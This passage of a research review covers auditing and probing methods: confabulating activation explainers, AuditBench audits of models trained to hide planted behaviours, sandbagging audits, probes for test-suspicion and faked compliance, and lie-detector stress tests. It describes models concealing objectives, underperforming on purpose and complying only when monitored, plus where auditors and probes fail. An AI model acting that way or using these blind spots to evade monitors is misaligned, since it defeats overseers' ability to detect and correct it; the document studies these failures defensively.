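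False details are harder to exclude. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. A wrong name can still help the reconstructor if it points to the right subject. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims hurt more when they were related to the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes a case in which reconstruction depended on an explanation's wording even though its content was false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the score, which compares a description with a single activation. Training therefore never rewards a description specifically for ruling out rival accounts.

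True information can also go unrewarded. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation of length 1 that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. If the reconstructor guesses "right", the squared distances for the four directions are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. A description that correctly says "horizontal" halves the possibilities by ruling out up and down, but the average of 0 and 4 is still 2, so the description earns no extra reward.

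### How much do explainers invent?

Lek and colleagues had a language model check the claims in descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". These figures probably overstate the rate of falsehood, because a correct claim about what the model being described was thinking would count as unsupported if the text didn't contain it.

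The descriptions were still informative. From them alone, a model could identify properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, 79% to 86% of the time, and pick the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. These results fit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' advice to read the descriptions for themes rather than details. They also put more trust in claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, because such claims were more often true in their tests. Recurrence is useful for measuring reliability, but rewarding it could teach an explainer to repeat claims it made up.

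The studies found different effects from further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and counted different things, so both results could be right, but neither shows that training makes the claims more reliable.

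Bazzani and Mossing tracked how useful the descriptions were for auditing. Results on all their tests improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. This resembles the collapse seen in training on votes, but the decline was much milder.

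They also tried rewarding claims that a judge could verify against the text and penalising false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong. Using the judge only for the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate without much harm elsewhere. A judge couldn't check claims about a model's hidden motives this way, because the text doesn't contain the answers.

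### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can restore ground truth by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether auditors find it. For Anthropic's auditing game in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this. The training text included an invented study describing such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. Because the team audited only a model that had a hidden objective, this result can't show how often they would have reported one in a model without it.

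AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the single model with 56. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and extra training taught the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most versions of the test it also had one other tool:

| Additional tool | Planted behaviour found |
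|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many raw texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Starting many replies for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

A helper model wrote the inputs for the three most successful tools. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

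AuditBench doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, because every model has a planted behaviour. The agent makes ten guesses and can succeed if any one is right, so nine false accusations don't lower its score. An agent that had the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time, more often than the real agent did with any tool. The real agent had to come up with its own hypotheses, so its successes took more than luck, but an auditor trained on this score would have no reason to avoid false claims. The honesty tool often made models admit to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false leads.

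Evidence from a tool doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. The Petri summaries directly described how one model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

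Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit the model from the 2025 game using an NLA. Agents with the NLA could discover the hidden objective without searching the model's training data, which earlier successful audits had relied on. In a typical case, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known bias of reward models. But the researchers had trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located a relevant feature. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Auditors who didn't already know the secret would have had to try several layers, without ground truth to show which descriptions to believe.

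Starting an explainer from the audited model can also create blind spots. Activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, too begin as copies of that model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues used one model fixated on Italian food and another fixated on military submarines. An oracle built from each model tended to miss that model's fixation but caught the other's. Several oracles built from the same model could therefore all report no problem when there was one.

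### Behaviour that nobody planted

Success with planted behaviours may not carry over to real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find than those that emerge from ordinary training. The original Llama model also has quirks, so an agent could report a real problem and get no credit because nobody had planted it.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to look for, and find, faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, which gave them independent evidence for the explanation. But we can't estimate a detection rate from a successful case, because nobody knows how many other problems the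 NLA missed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to detect when Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the NLA descriptions mentioned a test. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations.

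That 4% is one of the few available estimates of a false-alarm rate, but it comes from only 50 transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. It also measures suspicion of being tested, not hidden misconduct. If an auditor had a 4% false-alarm rate and caught all ten models that hide something in the earlier example, about 40 of its 50 accusations would still be false.

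The need for such tools is growing anyway. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards safety work that could have an effect within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning may leave out more. Anthropic already runs monitors that turn activations into text, but the team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

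## How can anyone tell whether label-free elicitation has worked?

Developers usually judge a method by testing it on questions with known answers, but label-free elicitation is most useful when nobody knows the answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If a probe finds nothing, developers can't tell from that result alone whether there was nothing to find or the probe doesn't work. They can still test the method on harder data with known answers and run some checks on the real task.

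### What happened when researchers made the tests harder

Most earlier tests had balanced answers, no distraction more prominent than truth and no unanswerable questions. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that break each of these conditions. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which judged statements without reasoning first. The methods they tested included CCS, principal component analysis, bootstrapping and easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the training carries over to hard ones. The easy questions were comparisons of two numbers.

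One experiment showed the model a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem and added a distracting statement that a professor had given the answer in one of them, which was picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding stray punctuation to one of the solutions changed most scores by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed most by less than 2. The professor's opinion is probably more prominent in the model's activations than punctuation or tense. Cluster normalisation, which had helped with similar distractions in earlier work, made no appreciable difference to the probes.

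Naturally occurring distractions did more damage. In one dataset of fact-checked political statements, accuracy was unrelated to political leaning. The prompt asked if each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method sorted the statements more by whether they were left-wing than by whether they were correct. In a dataset of comments from news sites, the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more so. Someone without an answer key would have seen clear, consistent answers from the probe and had no way to tell that they answered the wrong question.

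CCS and principal component analysis did at least as well as on balanced data when every maths solution in the training set was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right. This is surprising, because normalisation should remove the truth signal in both cases. The argument about normalisation is therefore a poor guide to when these methods fail.

The methods did worse at recognising malicious computer commands. Each example was a sequence of ten commands, and the malicious ones downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model, although it had learned only from number comparisons. On the smaller model it reached 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data. These scores may overstate how well the methods work, because a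 weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could have picked up on that model's style.

The last dataset was the mixture of maths solutions and political value claims on which label-free methods were overconfident. To compare confidence on the two subjects, the researchers measured relative confidence, the share of the total variance in a probe's scores that comes from differences among the maths scores:

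| Scores on maths | Scores on politics | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| All +1 | All −1 | 0% |

The first row is the ideal result, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that the methods failed for different reasons. Some had learned to tell maths from politics, as in the last row, while bootstrapping labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. Mixing two such different subjects is unrealistic and probably made methods more likely to learn the difference between subjects.

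These tests also gave the label-free probes some help from labels. The researchers used correct answers to decide which side of each probe meant "true", and they used the layer on which CCS had done best on ordinary maths problems. Choosing a side takes very few labels, but choosing a layer takes more. For example, if a probe sorts 80% of statements correctly, a majority of five trusted answers picks the right side 94% of the time.

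### Two possible remedies

Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes, hoping that if the most prominent feature wasn't truth, one of the others would be. One version, which needs no labels, adds probes one at a time and reverses any that disagree with the group so far on at least half the examples. As in any vote, the majority decides, so if most of the probes respond to the professor's opinion, the group will too.

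Their other idea was to add labels from easy questions. They trained some probes on the CCS loss for the hard questions plus an ordinary loss for the labelled number comparisons. They also tried weighting each probe in a group by e^(*s*/0.1), where *s* is its AUROC on the number comparisons minus 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 then gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a probe at chance. But the number comparisons never include a professor's opinion, so they can't distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that stops tracking it when a professor gives an opinion.

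Both remedies helped in some cases. Groups of principal components were the only method that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning, but they didn't solve the problem with the news comments. No method did well on all three challenges. The researchers didn't test fine-tuning, which might do better, or models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, which might make results worse in practice.

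### Do lessons from easy questions carry over?

The success of number comparisons on malicious commands is encouraging, but wider evidence on easy-to-hard generalisation is mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six datasets. They assumed that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

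1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty is right half the time, and one whose ability is a point higher is right 73% of the time. The study split each dataset into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, until some models did worse than before training. On a set of school science questions, almost nothing carried over between levels. On grade-school maths, Qwen models made moderate gains but Llama models made few.

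The training method seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy versions of a task, such as plans with three steps, improved results on harder versions with every method except plain fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning carried over best. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on harder problems did better at all difficulty levels than those trained on easier ones. Easy questions may therefore be useful but second best, and developers who lack answers to hard questions have to use them.

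These studies don't measure quite the right gap, because they test whether training carries over to questions that models find hard, while label-free elicitation is for questions that people can't check. Kordi and colleagues found little relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one maths dataset and −0.08 on another. A question that baffles people may therefore be easy for a model, in which case training may carry over to it without much trouble. But people also can't assume that the questions they find easy are easy ones for the model to start training on.

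A model can also learn the wrong thing from the easy task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers training a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. The model could practise predicting how models behave in evaluations, a seemingly relevant task that is easy to score. But this provides information only about behaviour in those evaluations, and a dishonest model may behave differently elsewhere.

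### Is the probe just reading the words?

The easiest check is to compare a probe with simpler tools on a task that has an answer key. One such tool is a probe with random weights, which can do surprisingly well on easy datasets. Another is a classifier that uses only the text. The one in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) counts how often each word appears in each prompt, scales down the counts of words that appear in most prompts, and fits one weight per word to predict the label. The paper also tries classifiers that use short sequences of letters, or only the length of the prompt.

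Comparing a probe with a simple text classifier can change how we interpret the probe's accuracy. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem trained a probe to detect when a Qwen model's reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested, and the probe was 95.1% accurate. Mehta (2026), in *PRISM*, trained a word-count classifier on the same sentences and got 96.5%. Its most useful words included "test" and "hypothetical". The probe may still have detected something in the model's internal state beyond the wording, but its accuracy isn't evidence of that.

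On a task without an answer key, developers could instead train the text classifier to predict the probe's verdicts. If it can reproduce nearly all of them from word counts, the probe may be responding to vocabulary. The result wouldn't prove this, because true and false statements sometimes do use different words.

A probe can pass this check and still detect the wrong thing. Mehta also trained probes to distinguish a model's compliant answers when the prompt said it was being monitored from those when the prompt said the conversation was private. Other researchers have proposed such probes as detectors of models that only pretend to comply. The probes had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.99 on two models, while text classifiers given only the answers reached at most 0.68. But the same procedure separated the models' refusals perfectly, and a refusal can't be faked compliance. The probes had learned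 to detect which prompt the model was given, and comparing them with a classifier given only the answers can't reveal this.

### Adding a distraction on purpose

Developers can also insert a feature unrelated to the answer and check whether the probe follows it, as Farquhar and colleagues did with random words and Alice's opinions. This doesn't require an answer key. If the developer picks a professor's opinion by tossing a coin, a probe that ignores it should match it about half the time. A match rate of 90%, or of 10%, means that the probe's verdicts mostly depend on the professor's opinion.

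A stronger version sets truth directly against the distraction. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published truth and lie probes this way, and each failed at least one test. In the obedience test, a model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", broke the rule and the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples had made false answers more probable than true ones. The role-play test presented true and false answers under the same prompt, such as an instruction to be a flat-earther. These are some of the AUROCs on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters:

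| What the probe learned from | Role-play | Likelihood | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements of simple facts | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A score near 0 means the probe ranked almost every pair backwards. The first three probes learned from known labels, so labels alone don't prevent this problem. In their training data, true answers were usually obedient too. The researchers designed the last probe to break that link, so its perfect score for obedience was expected. Its improvement on role-play is more informative.

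A probe that passes these tests may still fail on a distraction that wasn't tested. On a newer Gemma model, for example, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on obedience, likelihood and a third test of this kind, but only 0.171 on role-play.

### Changing the prompt and asking the impossible

Comparing verdicts from reworded prompts can establish a minimum error rate. Suppose two reasonable prompts lead to opposite verdicts on 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions. One verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the two prompts have an average error rate of at least 10%. Agreement doesn't establish a maximum error rate, because if both prompts lead a probe to sort statements by political leaning rather than truth, the verdicts may agree every time.

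Unanswerable questions test whether a method ever expresses doubt. They should resemble the real questions, or a probe may give them middling scores because of their topic rather than because they can't be answered. For example, a developer could remove a necessary number from half the problems in a maths set. High confidence on the altered problems would be a clear failure. But a method that is suitably unsure about them could still be wrong about the complete ones.

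### Rehearsing with the answers hidden

Researchers can test the whole procedure by rehearsing it on a similar task that has an answer key. One person picks the task and withholds the key. Someone else chooses the prompt, layer, settings and stopping point as they would on the real task, and scores the result only after making all of these choices. If they look at the key earlier, the score no longer measures how well the method works without one.

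Before probing Chinese models for censored knowledge, Casademunt and colleagues sensibly reproduced a published lie-detection result to check that their code worked. They then compared ten wordings of the instructions across every layer to find the best way to train their probes. Searches like this are common, but they depend on examples with known labels, so a rehearsal should leave them out unless the real task has such examples too.

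The choice of test task matters most. A method that scores well on grade-school maths may still fail on a task in which political leaning or the user's opinion stands out more than truth. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing on datasets with the difficulties that developers expect in practice, and auditors use models with planted behaviours for a similar purpose. Even these tests can't reveal a difficulty that only the real task has.

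### How precise is a small trusted sample?

The most direct check is to pay experts to answer a random sample of the real questions. If a method gets a share *p* of *n* answers right, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way with 50 labels and 5.5 with 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

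Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this formula makes small samples look more precise than they are. With a perfect score it gives a margin of zero, however few the questions. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays sensible in such cases:

| Trusted labels | Right | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% |
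| 200 | 160 | 74% to 86% | 74% to 85% |
| 50 | 50 | 100% to 100% | 93% to 100% |
| 200 | 200 | 100% to 100% | 98% to 100% |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured how often confidence intervals contain the true value. In one set of tests with 50 labels, Wilson intervals contained it 95% of the time, as they should, while another standard type contained it only 88% of the time.

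Fifty labels are enough to distinguish a method that works from one that performs at chance, but they can't reliably show that one prompt is five points better than another. They also often miss rare events. If 1% of command sequences are malicious, a random sample of 50 contains none 61% of the time, and a sample of 200 contains none 13% of the time. Developers need to add known malicious examples, but these may not resemble the ones they have missed.

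### Stopping at the right moment uses labels

Label-free training often improves a model before ruining it, and the reward can keep rising throughout. Choosing when to stop therefore requires known answers, and so does He and colleagues' collapse-step measure. Shafayat and colleagues used about 170 known answers to choose when to stop. At 80% accuracy, that many answers give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to locate the peak exactly.

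A paper that reports the best accuracy reached during a label-free run has used labels to choose the model, even if training didn't use them. *Don't stop me now* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary training, where the signal used for early stopping in effect determines which version of the model is kept.

Choosing the best version also inflates its score. Suppose 20 saved versions of a model are all 80% accurate, and a developer tests each on a fresh set of 50 questions. The highest score will be about 90% on average, by luck. Testing every version on the same 50 questions reduces this effect, because the scores rise and fall together, but doesn't remove it. To estimate the chosen version's accuracy fairly, the developer needs a second trusted sample that wasn't used to choose it.

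Answers that feed into the reward, such as those from spot checks, can't serve as that second sample. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends keeping some independent evidence outside the training loop, such as occasional expert audits, programs that can check a few answers, or a fixed evaluator from another model family. An evaluator from another family can still share the model's misconceptions, so it is the weakest of the three.

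### The questions nobody can answer

A trusted sample represents only the questions it was drawn from. Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions, experts can answer 600 of them, and the method gets 90% of those 600 right. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 54%, if it gets the other 400 all wrong, to 94%, if it gets them all right. Labelling all 600 wouldn't narrow that range. The developer would have to assume something about how accuracy changes between the questions experts can answer and those they can't, or find another way to check some of the 400, such as waiting to see whether a forecast comes true.
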